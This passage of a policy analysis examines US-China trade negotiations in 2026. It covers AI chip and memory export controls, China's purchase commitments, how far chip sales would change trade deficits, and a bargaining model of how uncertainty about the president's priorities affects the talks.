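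But a supplier can grow quickly from almost nothing and still not meet its customers' demand. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei will produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could buy at home that year, Epoch AI estimates that its output would rise to about 11 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion, but buying the same amount legally would raise output just as much. Access to foreign HBM could therefore still be very valuable to Huawei in 2028.

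CXMT may also take longer than these forecasts suggest. It has already fallen behind its plans for 2026, and according to Tom's Hardware's report on the HBM3E trial run, mass production will start in 2027 at the earliest. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and Samsung already sells HBM4. Patel and colleagues point out that CXMT can still buy advanced equipment from Japanese suppliers to make the vertical connections in HBM. If Washington persuaded Japan to stop those sales, CXMT would need longer to replace foreign memory, and Beijing would have more reason to want the HBM controls lifted.

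The concession is therefore probably worth most to Beijing in the next year or two, after the foreign stockpile runs out and before CXMT reaches high volumes. Washington would also give up the most by easing the control then.

Yet neither government is known to have raised HBM in the 2026 talks, and Washington never publicly answered the request reported in 2025. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Beijing has become more comfortable with the existing controls as its domestic supply chain has progressed, according to The Korea Times. That may explain why Chinese officials complain less about chips in general, but it is a weaker explanation for memory because China has made the least progress there.

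Chinese companies still appear to need HBM badly. The Standard reports that they have been buying it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers recently raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production. CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E even though most of its output may be unusable. So Beijing has more likely decided that Washington would refuse, or is still asking in private, as it apparently did in 2025.

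## What does the United States want?

Washington has never said publicly what it would accept in return for memory chips, but its wider aims in the talks are clearer. It most urgently wants rare earths. It also wants China to buy American farm goods and Boeing jets, and to stop exporting the chemicals that drug gangs use to make the opioid fentanyl. China can do all of this. But Washington also wants to stay ahead of China in AI and to help American chip companies sell abroad, and those two aims conflict when the buyer is China.

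The US list of demands is narrower than in Trump's first term. The Phase One trade deal of 2020 contained over 50 pages of commitments, mostly by China, on technology transfer, farm trade and intellectual property. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a discussion among China specialists in September 2025, one contributor described the new approach as "cobbling together short-term wins".

### What China has promised and delivered

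| US aim | What China promised | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | General licences for US users; action on shortages | US officials say China has delivered two-thirds of its commitment. China denies falling short. |
| Soybeans | 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year until 2028 | China reached 12 million in January 2026 and has ordered about 22 million since. |
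| Other farm goods | $17 billion a year until 2028, according to the White House | China will probably miss the 2026 target. |
| Aircraft | 200 Boeing jets | One airline has ordered 50, subject to approval. |
| Fentanyl ingredients | A halt to some chemical exports and strict control of others | US officials did not mention this in their November complaints. |
| Lead in AI | Nothing | Washington relies on its own controls. |
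| Chip sales | Nothing in public | Beijing admits few H200s, and Nvidia has stopped shipping them. |

US Trade Representative Greer said in October 2025 that heading off China's new rare-earth restrictions was "one of the major objectives of these talks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China reach tentative trade deal at Asia summit*. China suspended those restrictions at Busan, but shortages continued. At the May summit, China agreed to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, as well as US concerns about its limits on selling rare-earth processing equipment, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry did not mention rare earths in its account of the summit, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*.

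The estimate that China had delivered two-thirds comes from US officials who spoke to the Financial Times in September. Outsiders cannot easily check it, because the White House published no tonnage for rare earths after Busan. Bessent raised the shortfall that month with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, but supplies did not increase afterwards. Magnet shipments have done somewhat better, at about four-fifths of their 2024 level. Washington is also worried about China's limits on yttrium exports to Japan. Manufacturers need the metal for jet engines and missiles, and Japanese companies that make parts for American products have warned their government that stocks are dangerously low.

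China has a better record on soybeans. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Busan deal gave China until the end of 2025 to buy the first 12 million tonnes, and China was only a few weeks late. Hanrahan's *China Reaches 12 Million Ton US Soybean Purchase Pledge* reports that two state companies, Sinograin and COFCO, bought all of it. By early December, China had ordered about 22.2 million of this year's 25 million tonnes, according to a market analyst quoted in AgUpdate's *Soybeans*.

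Many of those soybeans will not reach China this year. By 12 November, Chinese buyers had committed to 17.2 million tonnes for the season, and US exporters had shipped China about 690,000 tonnes in the week to that date, according to *China Drives 80% Jump in U.S. Soybean Export Commitments* (Good, 2026). At that pace, deliveries would run well into 2027. The pledge mostly restores trade that the dispute interrupted. US soybean exports to China fell by 33% to 14.5 million tonnes in the fiscal year that ended in September, according to *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges* (Good, 2026), so they had been about 21.6 million tonnes the year before.

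Beijing also controls how long the buying lasts. September's tariff relief excluded soybeans, and China's 10% retaliatory duty keeps most private importers away, leaving the trade to state companies, according to *China soybean commitments are critical amid continued tariffs* (Ohio's Country Journal, 2026). Beijing stopped buying American soybeans in the summer of 2025 and could stop again.

The pledge on other farm goods looks much weaker. It calls for annual purchases worth about twice all US farm exports to China in 2025, which *China to buy at least $17 billion in U.S. agricultural products annually* (Jackson and Williams, 2026) puts at $8.4 billion. Beijing never formally confirmed the pledged amount, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Good's *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target* (2026). The White House said it would reduce the 2026 target because the year had already begun, but did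 not say by how much. In early November exporters had yet to report any wheat or corn sales to China this season. Some of the shortfall has commercial causes. China renewed permits for hundreds of US beef plants in May, but beef shipments have barely recovered because American prices are high and Chinese demand is weak.

The Boeing commitment is moving slowly too. The 200 jets fell well short of an expected 500, according to NDTV Profit's *Boeing Wins $7.4 Billion Order In Biggest China Buy In Years*. On 24 November Xiamen Airlines, a subsidiary of China Southern, agreed to buy 50 of Boeing's 737 MAX jets. The investment bank Jefferies understood this to be the first firm order from the 200, according to *China Southern orders 50 jets in Boeing's biggest China deal* (Zhu and Shepardson, 2026), but China Southern's filing does not confirm this. China Southern's shareholders and the Chinese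 authorities must still approve the purchase. The jets are due between 2031 and 2034, after Trump's term ends, so Beijing will have years to delay or cancel. In April the two airlines had agreed to buy 137 jets from Airbus.

Progress on fentanyl is the hardest to judge. China promised at Busan to stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and to control exports of others worldwide. Bessent and Greer told He on 6 November that China must keep its promises, and Greer's office named those on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). US officials may be fairly satisfied with China's action on fentanyl, or they may care more about the other items.

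China has also promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Zee News' *US and China agree on tariff relief on $30 bn goods* (2026).

### What each part of the government wants

Bessent, who leads the talks for the Treasury, would like a larger agreement. After meeting He in September, Bessent said they had been trying to see "if we could do a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent did not commit to finishing one by 10 January, and in November he said further progress depended on "concrete results" from China.

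In September 2025, after talks in Madrid about TikTok, Bessent described what China received as "the promise of things that won't happen", according to ChinaFile. He did not say which actions Washington had agreed to forgo, but the remark suggests that the Treasury considers withholding new measures a smaller concession than removing old ones. Beijing may see less difference between the two, since its most consistent request is for no new controls. The Treasury does not oppose all new controls, however, because it helped direct the remote-access rule.

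Greer wants to keep ordinary trade apart from sensitive technology. He calls the result "managed trade", according to The Korea Times. The United States would sell farm goods and medical devices, China would sell consumer goods, and both would exempt agreed products from future tariff disputes. He excludes the best AI chips from this arrangement because they are "the way we stay ahead in the race for superintelligence".

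The Commerce Department must both license and restrict chip sales, and its position is the hardest to determine. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said he wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, and BIS eased H200 licensing in January, but in November it restricted the rental of advanced chips abroad. These decisions are consistent if the department wants to let China buy limited numbers of older chips while denying it access to the best ones and to large foreign data centres. They could also reflect different pressures at different times.

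In an interview published in the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, asked why export controls were "so adamantly opposed by Commerce". He pointed to the year in which the Commerce Department added no companies to the Entity List, and to its failure to investigate Megaspeed thoroughly.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio has put more emphasis on the machines that make chips. In June he told senators that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's technological edge, and that the country could still lose its lead in AI if it did not sustain it, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). That view is compatible with selling H200s but much harder to reconcile with concessions on chipmaking equipment.

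Moolenaar does not demand a ban on every chip either. He said "the key question is what type of chips" and praised the administration for refusing to allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successors, the Rubins. For any chips that China may buy, he wants American customers to come first and the government to know where the chips go. He also wants to stop smuggling and remote access. The January rule on H200s already contains versions of several of these conditions, but Moolenaar wants Congress to write such safeguards into law so that they would outlast the current administration.

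### Nvidia's dependence argument

On 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that a ban on all chip sales to China would push the country to build up its own industry faster. He did so in written remarks for a closed-door interview with members of two House committees, where he also accepted that national security requires some limits on sales.

Huang thinks that a ban on Nvidia's sales to China shelters the Chinese chipmakers it is supposed to hold back. He reasons that Chinese AI companies will buy chips from someone. If they can buy from Nvidia, their programmers will keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei will have fewer customers and less money for its next design. If they cannot, Huawei gets a large home market without its strongest competitor. It can use the revenue and experience to improve its chips, then compete with American companies in other countries.

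Some people also argue that selling chips to China would give the United States leverage over it. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial research company Gavekal, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's, with Nvidia getting China hooked. This argument goes further than the claim that sales would weaken Huawei, because the leverage is useful only if Washington is willing to cut off supply.

Nvidia would profit from the policy Huang recommends, so he has reason to argue for it whether or not he is right. In 2025 he complained to investors that China's $50 billion AI market was effectively closed to American companies.

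Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disputes the central prediction. He wrote in January that China is determined to develop its own chip industry whatever Washington sells it. He argued that this will take many years and that American chips would give China a big boost in the meantime. Anthropic has an interest too, since it competes with Chinese AI developers. Huang and Amodei both expect China to keep trying to replace American chips, but they disagree about whether sales would slow that effort enough to justify the computing power China would gain.

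### Where the aims conflict

Selling some chips could help both Nvidia's revenue and America's long-term lead if Huang is right, but would help Nvidia at the expense of that lead if Amodei is right. Either way, the sales would give Chinese companies more computing power in the next few years, which the controls were meant to limit.

The need for rare earths also makes it harder to tighten controls. In September 2025, before BIS stopped adding companies to the Entity List, one contributor to ChinaFile's discussion thought that fear of losing Chinese export licences was making the administration less willing to expand chip restrictions. The contributor also thought US officials were reluctant to admit how much rare earth shortages affected American arms makers, and so concentrated on supplies for civilian industries.

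Tariffs pose a similar problem. The administration uses a 10% tariff to press China over fentanyl, and China keeps its own 10% duty on American farm goods. In AgUpdate's *Corn* (2026), Mark Soderberg of the brokerage ADM Investors thinks Washington will probably have to drop its tariff before China drops its duty and buys more corn and wheat. That would help farmers, but Washington would lose some of its leverage over the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

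Boeing faces a smaller version of the problem. The United States wants Chinese airlines to order American jets, but it has withheld guarantees on spare parts as leverage in later talks. Airlines expect to fly a jet for decades, so they have to consider whether they will always be able to repair it.

### What a chip concession would have to bring

For a manufacturer short of magnets, a chip concession would be worth making only if it brought more rare earths than China has already promised. Washington suspended the affiliates rule in return for rare earths. If it licensed more chips to obtain the missing third, it would be making a second concession for the same promise. Washington would need something new that Beijing could not later take back, such as enough rare earths to build a reserve before the chips left the United States.

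Farmers and Boeing would need firm orders beyond those that China has already promised or would place anyway. Boeing and Airbus forecast that China will need around 9,000 new jets by 2045, so even 200 is only about 2% of the market. Farmers might gain more if China removed its retaliatory duty, because private companies could then buy soybeans regularly. But Beijing has tied further farm purchases to tariff cuts, so Washington probably does not need to offer chips in return. On 5 November, China's Commerce Ministry said China would buy more if both sides carried out the cuts agreed in September.

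On fentanyl, the United States would gain from a verifiable fall in the supply of Chinese chemicals to drug producers. Here too, it has so far given tariff relief in return.

Nvidia needs China only to let its chips in and pay for them. BIS has already approved far more H200s than Chinese officials have allowed into the country, so more US licences might bring the company almost nothing. If Huang's argument is right, Washington would gain from the sales themselves as long as they displaced Huawei's chips, but Beijing limits imports largely to prevent that displacement.

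People who put America's lead in AI first would ask for something that offsets China's extra computing power. Soybean and jet sales cannot do that. Rare earth supplies come closer, because a shortage could slow American weapons production. China still bans exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to US military users, and lifting that ban would have some security value. It would help less with magnets, because American defence companies are barred from buying Chinese ones from 1 January. Moolenaar's conditions would limit the harm from a chip sale but give Washington nothing in return.

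If Washington offered to license another 500,000 H200s and China promised to buy 5 million more tonnes of soybeans a year, American farmers would gain, provided China kept its promise. Nvidia would gain only if Beijing also raised its import limits, and carmakers would still be short of magnets. Washington could also ask for rare earths and more Boeing orders until each industry was satisfied, but none of these concessions would reduce the computing power China received. Offering fewer chips would reduce it, but Nvidia would then sell less and Huawei would keep more of its customers.

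## Would chip sales narrow the US trade deficit?

Chip sales would narrow the US trade deficit with China slightly and the total US trade deficit hardly at all. A trade deficit is the amount by which a country's imports exceed its exports. Nvidia's recent sales to China equal about 6% of the annual US goods deficit with China, even if every chip counts as an American export. Many do not, because factories in Taiwan make them. Since 2024 the deficit with China has fallen by far more than chip sales could plausibly cut it, but deficits with other countries have grown.

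### Why the deficit with China is a target

Trump wants his tariffs to shrink trade deficits and bring factories to the United States, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). His officials see the deficit with China partly as a sign of unfair competition. They argue that state support leads Chinese factories to produce more than the market would otherwise demand, and that the excess sells abroad at prices American manufacturers cannot match. In November, the US Trade Representative's office blamed overproduction in China and other economies for tilting "the trade balance in their favor", as quoted in Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination* (2026).

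Most economists think a deficit with one country is a poor target, because it can shift to another country. If a tariff makes Chinese toasters too expensive, an American shop can order them from Vietnam. The deficit with China falls and the deficit with Vietnam rises, even if the Vietnamese factory uses Chinese parts. The total deficit depends on how much American households, companies and government together spend compared with what the country produces, because any excess has to come from abroad. A tariff on one supplier changes the total only if Americans also spend less or produce more.

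The 2025 figures in the Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, Annual Revision* (2026) fit this objection well.

| US goods deficit with | 2024 ($bn) | 2025 ($bn) | Change ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 297.0 | 202.7 | −94.4 |
| Taiwan | 73.8 | 146.6 | +72.8 |
| Vietnam | 123.2 | 178.3 | +55.0 |
| Mexico | 168.6 | 197.0 | +28.4 |
| Thailand | 45.0 | 71.7 | +26.6 |
| All countries | 1,200.9 | 1,234.6 | +33.8 |

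Not all of this trade was diverted from China. AP's *US Trade Deficit Declined in 2025* (2026) links the larger deficit with Taiwan to American companies buying chips and other equipment for AI. US imports of advanced technology products from Taiwan rose from $79 billion to $163 billion, and most of that increase would probably have happened without any tariff on China. Vietnam is a clearer case of diversion. US officials evidently agree, since they mention goods rerouted from other countries in their findings on Vietnam, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

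The US trade deficit with China shrank in 2025 because imports from China fell by $132 billion, but American exporters also sold $37 billion less to China.

Narrowing the deficit with China makes more sense as a goal if Washington mainly wants to depend less on China. Buying a toaster from Vietnam instead of China then counts as progress, even though the total US deficit stays the same. But selling chips to China doesn't serve that aim, because it leaves US imports from China unchanged.

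### The deficit in 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, the United States sold China $65.2 billion of goods and bought $156.4 billion, a deficit of $91.2 billion. The deficit was $128.8 billion in the same months of 2025, according to STL.News' *US, China Strike $30 Billion Trade Framework as Deficit Falls* (2026). At the 2026 pace, the full-year deficit would be about $156 billion (91.2 ÷ 7 × 12).

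Greer has projected a 2026 deficit of about $140 billion. That looks optimistic, because the deficit would have to average less than $10 billion a month from August to December. In July it was $15.2 billion after seasonal adjustment, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026).

By July, the US trade deficit with China was only its fourth-largest, behind those with Mexico ($27.5 billion), Vietnam ($23.3 billion) and Taiwan ($18.1 billion). The Bureau of Economic Analysis noted that the July deficits with Vietnam, Taiwan, Thailand, South Korea and Malaysia were each the highest on record.

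The total US deficit in goods and services was 29.6% smaller in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier, mostly because total exports rose. But in October the goods deficit reached $149.5 billion, its highest level since March 2025, according to *US goods trade deficit deteriorates further* (2026). Imports of capital goods, which include computers for data centres, were 80% higher than a year earlier. US spending on AI therefore raises the total deficit by much more than chip sales to China could reduce it.

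### How much would chip sales add?

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, which would come to $9.6 billion over a year at the same rate. The table compares that annual figure and two larger cases with the annual deficit of $156 billion. The middle case assumes that China buys all of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS has approved, at $25,000 each. The last case uses Huang's $50 billion figure for China's AI market.

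| Case | Sales ($bn) | Share of the annual deficit with China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's latest quarter, repeated for a year | 9.6 | 6% |
| All approved chips, sold once | 22 | 14% |
| Huang's estimate of the whole market, each year | 50 | 32% |

Even the first case now looks high, since Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The last case assumes that American companies win the entire market, which Beijing's import limits are designed to prevent. It would probably also require sales of Blackwell chips, which Congress is close to banning for at least 18 months.

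### Chips made in Taiwan

All three cases assume that each dollar of sales is a dollar of US exports. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the deficit figures come from customs documents, which track goods moving between foreign countries and US territory. A chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Shenzhen never enters US territory, so it leaves the US goods deficit unchanged even though a Californian company sells it.

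Some of the money may still show up elsewhere in the US accounts. For example, if a foreign subsidiary pays Nvidia to use its designs, the payment counts as a US export of services. But the deficit Greer cites covers only goods.

The H200, by contrast, must pass through the United States for testing, so US customs should record an import from Taiwan when the chips arrive and an export to China when they leave. The Census Bureau includes such re-exports of foreign goods in its export totals. Re-exports were worth $421 billion in 2025, nearly a fifth of all US goods exports.

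Suppose Nvidia sells a Chinese company $1 billion of chips, and customs valued them at $800 million when they arrived from Taiwan.

| Route | Deficit with China | Deficit with Taiwan | Total deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States, sent to China | Falls by $1 billion | No change | Falls by $1 billion |
| Made in Taiwan, sent straight to China | No change | No change | No change |
| Made in Taiwan, tested in the United States, sent to China | Falls by $1 billion | Rises by $800 million | Falls by $200 million |

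On those assumptions, $9.6 billion of H200 sales would cut the total US goods deficit by about $1.9 billion, less than 0.2% of the 2025 figure. The $800 million customs value is invented, and a lower one would make the cut larger. The deficit with China would fall by the full $9.6 billion whatever the customs value. The testing requirement, which was meant for security, therefore makes H200 sales improve the trade figures for China much more than the total.

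The RTX graphics cards that Chinese internet companies have ordered need no such test, so they will probably go straight from Asian factories to China. If they do, even billions of dollars of sales would not change the US deficit with China.

### The government's share of chip sales

Washington has also sought a share of the revenue from these sales. In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their China revenue from the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in exchange for export licences. Ray Wang, a chip analyst at the Futurum Group, saw the arrangement as an "opportunity to raise government revenue", according to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025). Treasury Secretary Bessent called it a "beta test" and suggested extending it to other industries.

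The 2018 act bans licence fees, so the legal basis for the 15% share was weak. Nvidia told investors later that August that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. Beijing was also discouraging companies from buying the H20, so the share probably raised little or no money.

The 25% charge on the H200 has a firmer legal basis, at least on paper. It is an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. However, the Congressional Research Service is unsure whether the arrangement is lawful.

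The administration does not appear to have published how much either charge has raised. If all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of China sales in the quarter to October had been H200s, and the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government would have collected $600 million, which is a rough ceiling for the H200. The real figure is probably lower, because customs charges the tariff on the import value and some of the sales may have been other chips. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, so it will owe little more.

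The tariff does not by itself improve the trade balance, because it moves money from Nvidia, an American company, to the US Treasury. If the Chinese buyer pays $1 billion with or without the tariff, customs records $1 billion of exports both times. The tariff improves the balance only if Nvidia raises its price to cover it and the buyer accepts. A higher price could also lead Chinese companies to buy fewer chips, which would reduce exports again.

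The payments do give the government a financial reason to approve sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, warned that they signalled American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

### The Board of Trade and the $30 billion lists

The administration's main effort to manage trade with China leaves chips out. The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi agreed on in May handles only goods that neither country considers sensitive. In September it recommended lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

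The White House published the two lists on 27 September. The US list covers 77 tariff categories of Chinese consumer goods, such as small appliances, highchairs and toys, but excludes toys with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. China's list covers 1,619 narrower categories, mostly farm products, coal, wood, cosmetics and medical devices. The documents give no rates or start dates, and importers must keep paying the current duties, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China “30-for-30” Tariff Lists Are Out, But Rates And Timing Are Not* (2026).

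About 90% of the goods should eventually get most-favoured-nation rates, the ordinary tariffs a country charges most of its trading partners. China's Commerce Ministry says both sides will cut tariffs at the same time, after completing their domestic procedures, according to Yeni Safak's *US unveils $30B China tariff-cut deal details*. NDTV noted that the first official accounts of the Shenzhen summit in November still gave no start date.

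Greer says the plan would improve market access for about 30% of US exports to China, according to RTTNews' *US, China Agree To $30 Bln Tariff Relief* (2026). Officials valued the lists using trade in 2024, when $30 billion was 21% of US exports to China. The same amount is 28% of the much lower 2025 total.

The $30 billion is also the value of existing trade that would get lower tariffs, so the gain in sales would be much smaller. If trade on both lists grew by 10%, each country would sell the other $3 billion more and the deficit would stay the same. US exports may have more room to grow, since many of the farm goods on China's list lost sales during the dispute. Even so, the plan would probably narrow the deficit by a few billion dollars at most.

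### The tariff announced in November

On 25 November Greer's office proposed a 20% tariff on most Chinese goods, along with tariffs on 13 other economies, to help replace the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February. Some Chinese goods would face a 10% tariff, and goods covered by US commitments under the Board of Trade would face no new tariff. The 20% rate could rise to 40% if China does not address American complaints about overcapacity, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026).

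The 20% tariff would raise duties on Chinese goods by less than 20 percentage points, because it includes a tariff that Washington imposed in July over forced labour. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* puts that earlier tariff at 12.5%, which would leave 7.5 percentage points to add. Steptoe puts the possible increase at up to 10 points. The 20% would come on top of tariffs from Trump's first term.

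The proposal is not yet in force. Companies can comment until 5 January, and hearings begin on 25 January, after the truce expires. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told Business Standard that Washington was using the threat of higher tariffs as "leverage" to get rare earths and farm purchases. A US official said the higher rate could apply if Beijing broke last year's deal.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that the proposal would bring the average US tariff on Chinese goods to about 31%, close to its level before the court ruling. That would probably keep imports from China low without cutting them as sharply as in 2025. The proposed tariffs on Vietnam, Taiwan and Thailand could make it harder for trade to shift to those countries. But Mexico faces no new tariff for now, and in July the United States had its largest deficit with Mexico.

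### Could ordinary goods meet the goal?

Washington has not published a target for the deficit with China, so the answer depends on what it would accept. If Greer's $140 billion is the goal, farm goods could do more than chips. At an assumed price of $400 a tonne, the 25 million tonnes of soybeans China promised to buy each year would be worth $10 billion. Adding the $17 billion it promised to spend on other farm goods gives $27 billion, nearly $19 billion more than all US farm exports to China in 2025. That is about twice Nvidia's annual sales at the latest rate, and all of it would count as US exports because American farmers grow the crops.

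China will probably miss the larger farm pledge this year, and the 2026 figures already include some of the soybeans. Customs will not count November's Boeing order until the jets leave the country in the 2030s. Farm sales to China also reduce the total US deficit less than they reduce the deficit with China, because if China buys American soybeans instead of Brazilian ones, Brazil will sell more to other countries, some of which would otherwise have bought from the United States.

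Selling China more chips and farm goods would not balance trade between the two countries. The extra farm exports and the entire $50 billion chip market Huang describes would together cover less than half of the $156 billion deficit. Tariffs have a much larger effect. The annual deficit has fallen by about $141 billion since 2024, mostly because Americans bought less from China. That drop is nearly 15 times Nvidia's recent annual sales to China.

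Washington therefore does not need a chip concession to keep reducing its deficit with China. But a president who wanted to reduce that deficit quickly might find chip sales attractive, because a $10 billion H200 order could appear in the export statistics within months.

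## Why does uncertainty about the president's aims complicate the talks?

A president who cared mostly about trade would accept less in return for loosening chip controls than one who cared mostly about security. Chinese negotiators can't be sure which kind of president Trump is, so they may offer too little and miss a deal that both governments would have accepted. His priorities may also change from one meeting to the next, and his officials may pursue aims of their own.

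Each problem calls for a different response from Beijing. If Trump has fixed minimum terms and is hiding them, Beijing can find them by raising its offers. If his terms keep changing, Beijing may do better to wait. If his officials disagree, Beijing needs to deal with someone who can overrule them. In November 2026 it mostly waited and dealt with Trump himself, which suggests that it worries more about changing terms and divided officials than about hidden terms.

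### A worked example

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight wars when some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is that each government knows things the other doesn't, such as how much it would give up to avoid a fight, and has reasons to mislead the other about them. The same reasoning applies to trade talks, though their failure does far less harm than a war.

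A negotiator's reservation value is the least they would accept rather than have no deal. Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that relief from a chip control is worth 100 to China. A trade-minded president would grant it for anything worth at least 20, while a security-minded president would want at least 80. China thinks the two types of president are equally likely, and it makes a single offer that the president can accept or refuse.

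| China's offer | Trade-minded president | Security-minded president | China's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Accepts, and China gains 80 | Refuses, and China gains nothing | 40 |
| 80 | Accepts, and China gains 20 | Accepts, and China gains 20 | 20 |

An offer of 50 would not help China, because a trade-minded president would accept 20 and a security-minded one would refuse even 50. China therefore offers 20, and the talks fail half the time. Yet a deal was always possible, since the relief is worth 100 to China and even a security-minded president would grant it for 80. Offering 20 is still a reasonable gamble, because it gains China more on average than offering 80 would. Fearon similarly expects a government to accept some risk of war in the hope of a bigger gain.

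China would offer 80 only if it put the chance of a trade-minded president below one in four. At one in four, the expected gain from offering 20 is 20 (¼ × 80), the same as the sure gain from offering 80. A trade-minded president therefore has a strong reason to bluff, because if he can persuade Beijing that he is security-minded, he gets 80 for something he would have sold for 20. He will say that chips are a national security matter and not for sale. A security-minded president will sincerely say the same, so Beijing learns nothing from the statement about which kind of president it faces.

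Asking the president directly doesn't help either. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Fearon writes that German leaders largely dismissed the warning because they knew Russia had reason to give it whether or not it would fight. For the same reason, Beijing can discount Trade Representative Greer's assurances that chip controls are off the table.

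Actions can be more convincing than statements if a bluffer would lose too much by taking them. A new chip control could be such an action, because a security-minded president would want it anyway, while a trade-minded one would be giving up sales and risking access to China's rare earths. But Beijing can infer the president's aims from the control only if it believes that he chose it.

### When the price changes

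Now suppose the president's demands are not fixed, and he is equally likely to be trade-minded or security-minded at each meeting. China can offer 20 and, if he refuses, offer 20 again. It would have a 75% chance of a deal within two meetings and an 87.5% chance within three. Its expected gain would rise from 40 with one meeting to 60 with two and 70 with three, minus whatever it loses from the delay.

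If the minimum offer the president will accept is fixed, a refusal of 20 suggests that the president is security-minded, so China should raise its offer to 80. (A trade-minded president who expected this might refuse 20 to get the higher offer.) If the minimum keeps changing, China learns little from a refusal about what the president will accept at the next meeting, so it has no reason to offer more.

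The administration's priorities on the H20 seemed to change during 2025. In early April, the White House shelved planned restrictions on the chip after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). One source said the change followed Nvidia's promise of new investment in American data centres. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. The administration imposed a licence requirement later that month, then promised Nvidia the licences in July.

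Chinese companies had already prepared for a ban by buying $16 billion worth of H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, according to a report by The Information that KIOS cites. Buyers who expect the rules to change stock up while they can, which weakens any control that Washington imposes later.

### What Trump has said about Blackwell

Trump's statements about Nvidia's Blackwell chips have been steadier than the H20's history might suggest.

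| Date | What Trump said or did |
|---|---|
| 11 August 2025 | Said he might allow sales of a Blackwell with 30% to 50% of its performance removed |
| 29 October 2025 | Said he expected to discuss Blackwell with Xi |
| 30 October 2025 | Said he and Xi had discussed semiconductors, but not the most advanced ones |
| 2 November 2025 | Said in a television interview that the United States would keep the most advanced chips for itself |
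| 8 December 2025 | Allowed sales of the H200, from the generation before Blackwell |
| 19 November 2026 | Said he would allow Blackwell sales in "two years or three years" |
| 20 November 2026 | Said only older chips should go to China, and that a deal with China was under discussion |
| 29 November 2026 | Ruled out Blackwell sales to China |

Since November 2025 the president has more or less followed the rule that China may buy a chip once Nvidia has something clearly better. The August 2025 remark doesn't fit that rule, because he was then considering a weakened version of Nvidia's newest design. But he never approved that chip, and within three months he had ruled out the most advanced ones.

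The rule leaves the timing open. On 4 November 2025, Bessent said Blackwell might be far enough behind to sell in 12 or 24 months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says NVIDIA's Blackwell Chips May Qualify For China Export* (2025). That meant between November 2026 and November 2027. A year later, Trump's estimate implied a date between November 2028 and November 2029, although his term ends in January 2029. In the same interview, he said Blackwell would be obsolete "in another year", as The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports.

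On 29 November Trump told reporters that Nvidia would release two chips "fairly soon" that would make Blackwell obsolete, according to Anews' *Trump says Nvidias new chips could make its Blackwell AI chip obsolete* (2026). The headline of Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026) presents the same remarks as a refusal to let China have Blackwell chips. He could approve the sales in 2027 or leave the decision to his successor, and either would be consistent with something he has said.

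In none of these statements does Trump say what he would want in return, which is what Beijing most needs to know. He came closest on 20 November, when a reporter asked whether he was considering easing the chip restrictions after seeing Xi. He replied, "We're talking about a very comprehensive deal with China," according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). He may have meant that chips were part of the deal, or he may have been avoiding the question.

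He then said, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." He added that China would make its own chips if the United States did not sell them. That implies that refusing to sell gains Washington little, which is a reason to allow sales even for small concessions. But he might say he doesn't mind if no chips go either because he doesn't care about the sales or because he is holding out for larger concessions.

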